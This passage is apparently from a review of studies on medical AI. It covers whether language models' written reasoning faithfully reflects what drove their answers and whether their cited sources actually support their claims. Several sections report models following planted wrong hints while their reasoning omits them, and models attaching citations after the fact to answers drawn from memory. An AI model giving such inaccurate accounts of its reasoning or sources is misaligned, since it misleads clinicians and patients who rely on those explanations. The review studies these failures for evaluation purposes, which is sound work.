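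An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, though. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither the edit nor their joint judgement clearly ruled out the original answer. The reasoning's failure to mention the edited details is therefore more worrying than the unchanged answers. A model could take account of a detail without repeating it, but the figure was almost the same (74.3%) in a second check that used a language model to judge the meaning of the reasoning instead of looking for particular words. A physician who reads closely can at least notice when the reasoning describes the wrong form of the disease.

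### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers add a known influence to the prompt that a complete explanation should mention. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus chose the hinted answer in 80% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Accuracy fell from 87–91% to 13–26%.

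Claude's reasoning acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of 100 cases, and the other two models' reasoning never did. Claude was no less likely to follow the hint when its reasoning acknowledged it, so the acknowledgement helped only readers who noticed it. The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", which would miss subtler acknowledgements.

Following a hint and failing to mention it are separate faults. Models learn to follow instructions, and a hint such as "The correct answer is B" looks much like an instruction. But a physician who reads a confident argument for B that doesn't mention the hint will think the model found support for B in the case.

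A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then a question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a similar cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%. Newer models may be more robust, or the medical questions may have been easier.

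Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tried seven kinds of misleading hint on 1,804 medical questions, including a user's suggestion, an appeal to a guideline and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each kind of hint pointed to one of two options in turn. A case counts as a switch if the model chooses the hinted option after choosing a different one without the hint. The useful measure of openness is then

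acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches

The formula printed in *MedOmni-45°* divides by all hinted questions, not just those where the model switched its answer. If a model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 30 of those 40, that formula gives 30% and the one above gives 75%. The reported scores make sense only as shares of the switches, because they reach 84% for a model that resisted hints better than average.

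That model was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%, although it had the highest accuracy of the seven models. The average rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was below 10% for hints that referred to the model's own earlier answer or were hidden in structured information about the question. A language model identified the acknowledgements, and people checked a sample of its classifications.

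Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the largest of these tests, which also used the newest model, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. To each of 8,627 medical questions, they added either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the response mentioned the cue.

| Model | Chose the false answer after a made-up claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the claim | Response omitted the assertion |
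|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 was the hardest to mislead, but it still accepted the bare assertion about half the time. An assertion attributed to an authority raised its share of false answers by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 for one attributed to a patient. The cues appeared far more often in the two open models' reasoning traces than in their responses. Those traces omitted a cue in at most 19% of cases, but a clinician using GPT-5.4 can't read its trace.

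An omission isn't always a fault. When GPT-5.4's response didn't mention the made-up claim, the model had accepted the false answer only 2% of the time, so it had mostly disregarded the claim and had little to acknowledge. The rate was 61% when the response didn't mention the bare assertion. Any study that counts all omissions as unfaithful will therefore exaggerate the problem. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A short explanation may also leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly.

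Linzmayer and Elhadad partly answer this objection by testing whether unmentioned cues had shaped the text. They took 40 traces in which the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had reached the false answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the opening part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish it 30 times. Since the cue was gone, anything that made the false answer more likely had to come from the text. With made-up claims, the probability of the false answer typically reached one half about 35% of the way through the trace, compared with 72% for bare assertions.

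In these cases, the reasoning did influence the answer, but it omitted why it favored that answer. This is compatible with the small effect of edits in Xu and colleagues' study, because a text that argues for one option throughout can still lead to that option after a step is removed. The 40 traces came from one small model, and the researchers did not compare them with ordinary traces, in which the answer may also become stable only late in the reasoning.

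These cues are artificial, but similar ones occur in practice. A doctor may mention a suspected diagnosis in her question, or a mistaken diagnosis may pass from one clinical note to the next until it looks like established history. If a model takes its answer from the doctor's suspicion but justifies it with the patient's symptoms, it will seem to have confirmed the diagnosis independently.

### Taking away the correct answer

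In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of shortcut by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In their example, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A model that reasons its way to reassurance should choose the new option because reassurance is no longer listed, while one that matches a familiar case to a familiar answer may pick another option. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of 100 questions, and the researchers used only those.

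All six models did worse, even though each was instructed to write out its reasoning. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 down 8.8 percentage points and o3-mini down 16.2. Llama-3.3-70B lost 38.2 points and fell to 42.6%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37. Six models are too few to show that the reasoning models' training caused their smaller losses.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as evidence of pattern matching. It could also reflect the format, because rejecting every other option is harder than recognising a good one, and a model may have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in examinations. The study had no group of doctors answering the altered questions, so we don't know how much accuracy a competent person would lose. It also scored only the answers, so we don't know whether a model wrote sound reasoning and then chose an option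 that didn't follow from it, or whether the reasoning went wrong as well. A clinician could catch the first kind of failure by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

### Prompts, training and access to the reasoning trace

A developer who wants more faithful reasoning can change the prompt or choose a model with different training. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices using Matton and colleagues' correlation score. It tested GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models on 20 MedQA questions.

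The largest gains came from instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, often with human feedback. The larger Llama model scored 0.217 with tuning and 0.084 without it, and the smaller model scored 0.286 with tuning and 0.019 without it. But the 90% intervals overlap widely. For the larger model, they run from −0.07 to 0.51 with tuning and from −0.21 to 0.38 without it. McMillan and colleagues add that untuned models write longer, more confusing explanations and react more erratically to edited questions, so tuning may improve the measurement more than the faithfulness.

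No prompt was best for every model:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, no examples | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| Reasoning first, ten examples | 0.206 | 0.153 | 0.282 |
| Answer first, then explanation | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |
| Key facts hidden until the model requests them | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.253 |

When the key facts are hidden, the model sees placeholders such as "location" and must request the ones it needs before reading them, so a fact it didn't request can't influence the answer. This method scored no better than ordinary reasoning for two of the three models, and accuracy fell from 92% to 86% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 78% to 61% for the larger Llama. Asking for the explanation after the answer lowered the score for two models and raised it for the third. With 20 questions, most of these differences could be chance, so they aren't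 a reason to stop having models write their reasoning before the answer.

Less accurate models tended to score higher for faithfulness. The smaller Llama model had the highest score when given no examples, but it answered only 44% of the questions correctly. Its faithfulness score is not a good reason to choose it for a clinic. Its answers may just have been easier to change.

Training for reasoning gives mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' study, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 overlooked edits to the question in 51% of cases, below the average of 72.9%, but HuatuoGPT-o1, a reasoning model trained for medicine, overlooked them in 80%. Editing the written reasoning hardly changed either model's accuracy. QwQ-32B's high acknowledgement rate in the hint tests is more encouraging, but it also comes from a single model.

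Access to the trace may help more than any of these prompts. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a second language model to spot answers that a false cue had influenced, without showing it the cue or the correct answer. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers. Given a description of the typical warning signs, it caught 78% of the influenced answers from gpt-oss-120b's trace, but only 23% from the same model's responses and at most 32% from any model's responses. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the description using the same data. Without the description, the second model caught 46% from the trace and at most 18% from any model's responses.

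## Attaching citations and checking that they support the answer

A clinician can't read GPT-5.4's reasoning trace, but she can open an article the model cites and compare it with the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. Whether a source is adequate depends on how strong the evidence is and whether it applies to the patient. Whether it exists and supports the claim depends largely on how the system attached the citation.

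### Three ways to attach a citation

When a model cites from memory, it writes the reference by predicting likely words, so it may combine a real author, a real journal and a plausible title into an article that doesn't exist. *MedCite* tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and UltraMedical, in this way and found that only a small proportion of their references existed. GPT-4o was better at producing well-formed references, but they were all from before 2018, so a clinician asking about a newer drug would have got no current source.

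A model can also cite retrieved documents by number as it writes, as in the statin example. These documents exist because the software supplied them. But the system retrieved them to match the question, and the answer may contain sentences that none of them covers. The model may still attach the number of the nearest passage to such a sentence.

Alternatively, the system can search for a separate matching source for each sentence after the model writes it. The answer still comes from the model's training, however, and a search of a library as large as PubMed (24.6 million documents in this study) can find some support for many wrong or irrelevant statements.

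An experiment in *MedCite* shows that answers can become more accurate while citation support declines. Llama-3-8B answered yes/no questions from BioASQ with and without retrieved documents, and in both conditions the system looked for citations only after the model had finished. The documents raised accuracy from 71.4% to 82.9%, but the share of statements that the citations fully supported fell from 59% to 49%. The researchers point out that citation scores measure whether a source supports a statement, and a source can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question. A model without documents may also write more general sentences, which are easier to find sources for.

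### Searching before and after writing

The system that the researchers built combines two of these methods:

1. It retrieves documents for the question.
2. The model writes an answer from them and cites them as it goes.
3. The system searches again, using each statement in the answer as the query.
4. A language model decides which of the new documents to cite for the statement.
5. The software merges the two sets of citations and removes duplicates.

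The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The citation score is an F1 score, which combines the two measures defined below and has a maximum of 100.

| When the system cites | Correct, BioASQ | Correct, PubMedQA | Citation score, BioASQ | Citation score, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While writing from documents | 92.6% | 75.6% | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| After writing without documents | 87.7% | 50.6% | 80.3 | 79.0 |
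| Both while and after writing from documents | 92.6% | 75.6% | 84.4 | 86.5 |

The middle row shows that a well-referenced answer can be wrong. Without documents, GPT-4o was right about half the time on PubMedQA, which is worse than a system could have done on the original test by always answering "yes", yet its citations scored 79. The combined method kept the accuracy of the first row and had the best citations, but UltraMedical's citation score on PubMedQA was lower with the combined method (53.1) than when the system searched only after answering (62.2).

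Other experiments, with Llama-3-8B, separate the effects of the design choices. When the system could cite only the documents it had already retrieved for the question, the citations fully supported 55% of statements, and 41% of citations were relevant. A new search for each statement raised these figures to 66% and 48%. When a language model chose among the search results, the share of fully supported statements stayed at 66%, but the share of relevant citations rose to 61%. With a much smaller classifier trained on medical text instead, 55% of citations were relevant, so it may be a sensible choice where cost matters.

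The type of search mattered too, with keyword search finding support for 78% of statements and embedding search for 66%. Embeddings find passages with similar meanings, which is often not good enough for a citation. When the model wrote that chlorotoxin is a type of peptide, the embedding search returned a document about calitoxin, a different toxin. Using embeddings to rank the keyword results added almost nothing.

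Once the two sets of citations are merged, the reader can no longer tell which documents the model was given as input when it wrote the answer and which ones the system found later. These scores don't measure that loss. A developer could easily label each citation to show which set it came from.

### Checking a citation by hand

A reviewer should save an answer before auditing it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which tested models on neurocritical care, notes that the same prompt may produce different references the next time. The audit then has four steps.

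1. **Split the answer into single claims.** One response in the SourceCheckup study, described below, gave the share of people with a certain gene variant who develop disease from iron overload as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. These are two claims, and a source might support only one of them. Each claim should keep its conditions, such as the dose or the type of patient.
2. **Confirm that the source exists.** The reviewer opens the link or looks up the identifier in a database such as PubMed.
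3. **Confirm that it is the source named.** She compares the title, first author and year in the answer with the database record.
4. **Decide whether it supports the claim.** She reads the source and records whether it establishes the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicts it.

A citation can fail the third step and pass the fourth. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers found links that led to a different source from the one cited, although that source contained the information. They also found a real and correctly linked source that did not contain the information.

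The fourth step takes the longest and leaves the most room for disagreement. *MedCite* gives the example claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A source might report only that many of these patients had raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A cardiologist would say this supports the claim, while a reader without medical training would find no mention of cardiac injury. The reviewer therefore needs enough medical knowledge to understand the source, but shouldn't use it to fill gaps in the source.

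### Citation recall and precision

To compare systems, researchers turn these judgements into two scores. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, define them for medical text such as clinical notes, in which the citations point to lines of the conversation between doctor and patient. The same definitions work for articles. Let s be a statement, C the set of sources it cites, and c one of those sources, and let ⇒ mean "establishes":

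citation recall of s = 1 if C ⇒ s, otherwise 0

citation precision of c = 1 if C ⇒ s, and either c ⇒ s or C without c no longer establishes s; otherwise 0

Citation recall measures whether the sources cited for a statement together fully support it. Citation precision measures whether each source is needed for that support or is sufficient by itself. For a whole answer, recall is averaged over the statements and precision over the citations.

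Suppose a system gives a four-sentence answer to the physician's question about her patient on warfarin. The INR measures how slowly blood clots.

| Sentence | What the sources contain | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the INR in patients on warfarin [1]. | 1 reports this | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| It slows the breakdown of warfarin, and patients on both drugs have more serious bleeds [2, 3]. | 2 covers the breakdown, 3 the bleeding | 1 | 2 of 2 |
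| Nitrofurantoin is an alternative if her eGFR is at least 45 [4, 5]. | 4 is a guideline with this advice, 5 a trial in children with ear infections | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| If she must take the first drug, halve her warfarin dose and check her INR within a week [6]. | 6 recommends the INR check but doesn't mention the dose | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and citation precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.71. Sources 2 and 3 both count, even though neither supports the whole sentence, because removing either would leave part of it without support.

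These numbers depend on the scoring rules. *MedCite* counts a citation as precise if it supports any part of the statement, so source 6 would pass and precision would rise to 5/6. If the reviewer first split the answer into single claims, she would find support for five of the six. This procedure is better because it shows exactly which claim lacks support, namely the instruction to halve the dose. Leaving a sentence uncited lowers recall but not precision, so a developer who reports only precision can raise it by citing less.

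Neither score reflects how much harm an unsupported sentence could do. The one unsupported claim in this answer is also the one most likely to hurt the patient, but both scores would be the same if that claim had been a harmless remark about drinking water.

### How often sources support the answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline called SourceCheckup to measure how well the sources cited by commercial models support their answers. They put 800 questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, and sometimes contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 model, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources given, and nearly half of responses contained at least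 one such statement.

A preprint of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method and gives results by model for an earlier test with 1,200 questions. For that test, the researchers took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website for patients, UpToDate's articles for physicians and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 wrote one new question from each page, so no model could have memorised the questions, as it might have memorised those in MedQA. A doctor checked 100 of the questions and found that each one matched its page and had an answer.

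Each model wrote a short answer with a list of sources. GPT-4 split the answer into single statements, and a program downloaded the sources. GPT-4 then judged whether each source supported each statement, so a response with three statements and two sources needed six judgements. A statement passed if any source in the response supported it, even one that the model had attached to a different sentence. This rule favours the models, since a reader who followed the link beside a sentence might not find support for it there.

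| Model, queried on 20 January 2024 | Links that worked | Statements with support | Responses with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The last four models had no web access, so they cited from memory. The Internet Archive held copies of at most 6.5% of the broken links sampled from each model, which indicates that most were invented rather than links to pages that had since disappeared. Between 44% and 68% of these models' working links supported no statement in the response, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with web search.

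That 4% seems inconsistent with the 31% of statements without support. The likely explanation is that GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its responses, although the prompt asked for them. Every statement in those responses counts as unsupported. If those responses were of average length, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points, and the sources in the remaining responses supported roughly 87% of the statements. The 31% therefore combines missing citations with misleading ones, although a missing citation is much less dangerous because a clinician can see at once that it is missing.

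Support also varied greatly with the source of the questions. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported responses to nearly 80% of the questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from Reddit. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are open-ended and may contain mistaken premises. Clinicians' questions about a particular patient are probably more like the Reddit questions in these respects, though worded differently.

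All of these figures depend on GPT-4's judgement of support, so the researchers had three doctors assess 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while any two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because a majority view is more stable than one doctor's opinion. Individual doctors agreed with the majority 90% to 95% of the time, though their own views helped form it. GPT-4 agreed with each individual doctor 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that GPT-4 had judged unsupported, and they confirmed 105 of those judgements. This second check covered only statements that GPT-4 had rejected, so it doesn't show how many unsupported statements GPT-4 accepted.

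### From invented articles to wrong identifiers

The most conspicuous error in older models was the invented reference. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) asked three models to find the studies that belonged in 11 reviews of shoulder problems. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

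Newer models with web search rarely invent an article, but they often point to the wrong one. *AI models fail at medical citations* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes an August 2026 preprint in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these errors, 77% were real PubMed identifiers that belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% were fabrications, or fewer than two per thousand of all references checked.

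Most of the errors Yesil Science counts are mismatched identifiers, although it introduces the result as real papers cited for claims they never made. An answer fails the third step of the check if it names one article and gives the identifier of another, even though the named article may well exist and support the claim. A reader who clicks the link would land on an unrelated paper and, if she noticed, would have to search for the right one. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the sources supported the text.

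The task also differed from question answering because each review had about 30 references, far more than a typical clinical answer, and a long list may give a model more opportunity for error. System design matters too, because a model that writes out an eight-digit identifier can get a digit wrong or give the number of another paper. This error should rarely occur in a retrieval system where the model writes only "[3]" and the software fills in the link, which may partly explain why Lotan, Omar and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references from OpenEvidence.

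Some AI systems still fabricate references. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and, according to a published review of the preprint, found hallucinated references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8%. Authors and editors also miss some fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in published papers, or about one in 24,000.

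Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, cite an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate. This figure isn't directly comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%, because the definitions differ and much of the 30% may reflect missing citations. But a system that quoted the literature perfectly would still repeat some of these errors when it relied on one paper's account of another.

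### Automatic checkers

Checking every claim by hand takes far longer than the few minutes a clinician has, so developers are trying to automate it. Shin and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a language model checks the references, on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It flagged 60 of the 62 problematic ones (a sensitivity of 96.8%), including every fabrication and every wrong identifier. It passed 98.6% of the sound references (its specificity), which implies three false alarms among 208.

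This is very good, but the test included only 62 problematic references, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 99%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. At GPT-5.5's error rate of 11.5%, about nine in ten flags would be right. If a better system produced 10,000 references and only 100 were bad, the checker would flag about 97 of the bad ones and about 139 of the good ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

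Programs that check whether an article supports a claim also can't be assumed to be as accurate as this checker. Their task requires judgement about whether the article establishes the claim, while this checker only has to look up whether an identifier belongs to the named article.

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025), from the drug company Novo Nordisk, checks an answer by having a language model break it into "triples" of subject, relation and object. For example, the sentence "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease" becomes (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels) and (homocysteine, is a risk factor for, heart disease). The software looks for each triple in the retrieved documents and uses a language model to judge the ones it can't match exactly. It also searches a knowledge graph,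 a large database of such relations that the company has extracted from articles, trials and patents.

The two searches let TripleCheck distinguish a doubtful claim from a poorly cited one. If a triple appears in the knowledge graph but not in the retrieved documents, the claim may be true but poorly cited. About 10% of the unsupported or contradicted claims in SciFact, a set of expert-labeled scientific claims, fell into this group, including the claim about vitamin B12 and homocysteine. An ordinary checker would reject that claim, while TripleCheck suggests finding a better source.

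On SciFact as a whole, TripleCheck had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.70. These scores cover three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), so they are not the sensitivity and specificity of a test for bad citations, but they show that the tool makes many mistakes. A simpler classifier trained on medical text scored 0.79 on the same data, though it doesn't break down the answer as TripleCheck does.

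Triples can also lose the conditions that matter most to a clinician. In one example in *TripleCheck*, a claim that a protein represses another "in response to" a third becomes two triples, neither of which records that the repression depends on the third protein. In the warfarin answer, the triple "nitrofurantoin treats bladder infection" would be well supported, but the condition about kidney function would be lost.

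TripleCheck never changes the answer, and users decide what to do about its alerts. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that systems need to correct each faulty claim as well as detect it. Correction would save the clinician time, but if the checker wrongly flagged a true warning in the answer, the system might delete it without the clinician knowing.

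### One language model as the judge of another

Most of these checkers are themselves language models, and they may share the faults of the models they check. If both learned in training that a claim is true, the checker may pass it even though the source doesn't establish it. A checker can also reject a claim that the source does support, for example by failing to connect raised troponin with cardiac injury. It might also favour text from its own model family. To test for this, Wu and colleagues had doctors assess statement-source pairs from Claude 2.1 as well, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors about equally often (89%, compared with 88% for its own statements).

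Percentages of agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because two judges who usually answer "supported" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and a doctor each find support in 80% of pairs. They would agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an observed agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only about 0.63.

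*MedCite* reports the agreement (kappa) between several models and medical experts on whether the sources fully support a statement, and on whether a single source supports at least part of it.

| Judge | Full support | At least partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI, a medical classifier | 0.26 | 0.19 |

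No model came close to the experts on full support. GPT-4o did worse than two much smaller models, and the medical classifier did worst of those in the table, so a judge should not be trusted just because it is well known or medically trained. The researchers regard the best of these agreements as high, but that seems too favorable. Newer models are probably better, but a developer can find out only by having clinicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample should include statements that the judge passed, because a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

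A weak judge can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose that 5% of a system's statements lack support, and that the judge flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the supported statements. The measured rate of unsupported statements will be 14% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%), nearly three times the true rate. A system with no unsupported statements would still be given a rate of 10%, so it would look only slightly better than the first.

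### Whether clinicians open the sources

Clinicians may still want to read the sources themselves, no matter how a system checks its citations. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands about how they make sure an answer is valid. Some relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread the text, or challenged the model with further questions. Others checked the references, which gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity, an AI search tool, because it let the doctor check which sources it had used.

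Interviews like these show that some doctors look at sources but not how often, and people tend to overestimate how carefully they check. An operator could use usage logs to measure what share of the displayed citations clinicians open and how long they stay on the page. It would be even more useful to know whether they open more sources when the answer is wrong. If they open the same few either way, the links are not prompting them to check more carefully when they need to.

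Even after opening a link, a clinician may be unable to check the answer. A PubMed link leads to an abstract, and the full article may be behind a paywall. The passage that answers a question is often outside the abstract, as it was in the Evidence Inference data.

A clinician with three minutes can't open every source, so it matters which ones she chooses. If one of eight citations is faulty and she opens two at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it. She would do better to start with the source cited for the sentence she is about to act on. In the warfarin answer, that sentence might be the instruction to halve the dose, and on opening source 6 she would find that the system had no evidence for it.

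## Whether the cited evidence was used, is strong and fits the patient

Suppose the physician opens source 1 in the warfarin answer and finds that it does report a higher INR with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The citation passes the check for support, but she still doesn't know whether the model took the claim from that source, whether better studies disagree, or whether the patients in it resemble hers. These questions depend on information outside the sentence and its source, so a checker that compares only those two texts can't answer them.

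### Testing whether the model used the source

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Most evaluations check only for support. A model can fail the causal condition by generating an answer from memory and then finding a document that supports it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer Berlin from memory and cite a page that confirms it. The text would be the same if the model had taken the answer from the page.

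A citation that the software adds afterwards can't be faithful in this sense. One that the model writes with the sentence may be, but a developer has to test whether it is by changing the documents while keeping the question the same.

| Change to the documents | Expected result if the model used the source | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited document | The statement changes, disappears or loses its citation | Another document may contain the same fact |
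| Alter the key fact in it | The answer follows the altered fact | The model may reject an edit that conflicts with its training |
| Swap it for a document with the opposite finding | The conclusion reverses, or the answer reports a conflict | The new document may differ in other ways, such as the size of the study |

Suppose a developer changes the kidney-function threshold for nitrofurantoin in a retrieved guideline from 45 to 30 and asks the same question 50 times. In this invented case, 15 answers give the new threshold, and 35 still give 45 while linking to the edited guideline. All 35 would have passed a check for support against the original guideline. The test shows that correcting the guideline would often fail to correct the answer. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the guideline in those 35 runs, since the model may have processed the new number but relied more on what it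 learned in training.

Wallat and colleagues ran a different test, based on the idea that a model shouldn't cite irrelevant text if its answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers, on general questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

1. The system retrieved five passages, and the model wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
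3. They asked the question again with the altered document among the passages. The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases.
4. Among those cases, they counted how often it cited the altered document for the phrase.

The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. A bare phrase at the end of a document is not evidence, so the model was apparently matching words.

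Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations, but that figure applies to documents they had doctored, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. The genuine source could also still be among the passages, so the model may have taken the answer from it and then added a spurious second citation. The experiment is therefore good evidence of careless citing, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The researchers call the test preliminary, and they tried only one model.

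The same behaviour could easily occur with medical questions. The small model in the MedCite experiments answered most of BioASQ's yes/no questions correctly without any documents, so it could have answered from memory and cited whatever the search returned. A medical test would be more informative if it used questions on which the model's memory and the documents disagree, such as questions about guidelines that changed after the model was trained.

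### Whether it matters where the answer came from

A physician who has read the source cited for a claim and found it sound has a good reason to believe the claim. How the model arrived at the claim then matters about as little as where a colleague first learned it. Kell and colleagues' criteria don't require that the model used the source it cites, which seems right for a single answer that someone has checked.

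Wallat and colleagues argue that medical documents are often too complex for a simple check. A reader who can't fully assess a source may take the link to it as a sign that the model used it, and so trust the answer.

A more serious problem arises when the evidence changes. Cardiologists used to put stents in the narrowed arteries of many patients with stable angina, until two large trials, COURAGE and later ISCHEMIA, found that stents did not prevent deaths or heart attacks in these patients. A model that had learned the older view might recommend stenting from memory, and a search for a matching paper would easily find one among the many that favoured stenting, so the citation would pass the check for support. Adding the new trials to the library would not help if the model did not use the papers it retrieved.

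So a clinician who verifies a claim today can reasonably ignore where it came from, but a hospital that will use the system for years can't. The hospital is also much better placed to run the test, for example by altering a few dozen guidelines before it buys the system.

### How systems rank evidence

Even when a model uses its sources, its answer depends on which ones the search retrieves. *Behind the Magic*, an opinion piece in Sensible Medicine by the graduate student Alex Knapp, also uses the example of stenting. Just after COURAGE, a search would have found more papers for stenting than against it. Similarity scores measure whether a paper is on the same topic as the question, not how good the study was or whether a later one overturned it. Knapp cites an estimate by Prasad and Cifu that about 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*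 reversed an accepted practice. She also cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other.

Knapp suggests giving extra weight to recent papers, strong study designs, large samples and credible sources. The simplest way is to add a bonus to the similarity score, such as 0.2 for a randomised trial and nothing for a case series. If the question is about stents for stable angina, a trial on that subject then rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and overtakes a case series with 0.86. But a trial of stents during a heart attack, when they do save lives, also rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and overtakes the case series, even though it studied the wrong patients.

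Companies disclose little about how their commercial systems rank sources. One reader of Knapp's article asked OpenEvidence about its ranking, and it replied that it weights study design, source and date. A language model generated this description of its own software, so it's poor evidence of how the software works.

According to *OpenEvidence*, a 2025 article about medical students on clinical rotations, the OpenEvidence platform showed users sources labelled "New Research" or "Leading Journal". Neither label describes a study's design, and a small observational study could receive both. Lotan and colleagues found that most of the references OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts were recent and high-impact, which makes outdated answers less likely but doesn't show that the studies were strong.

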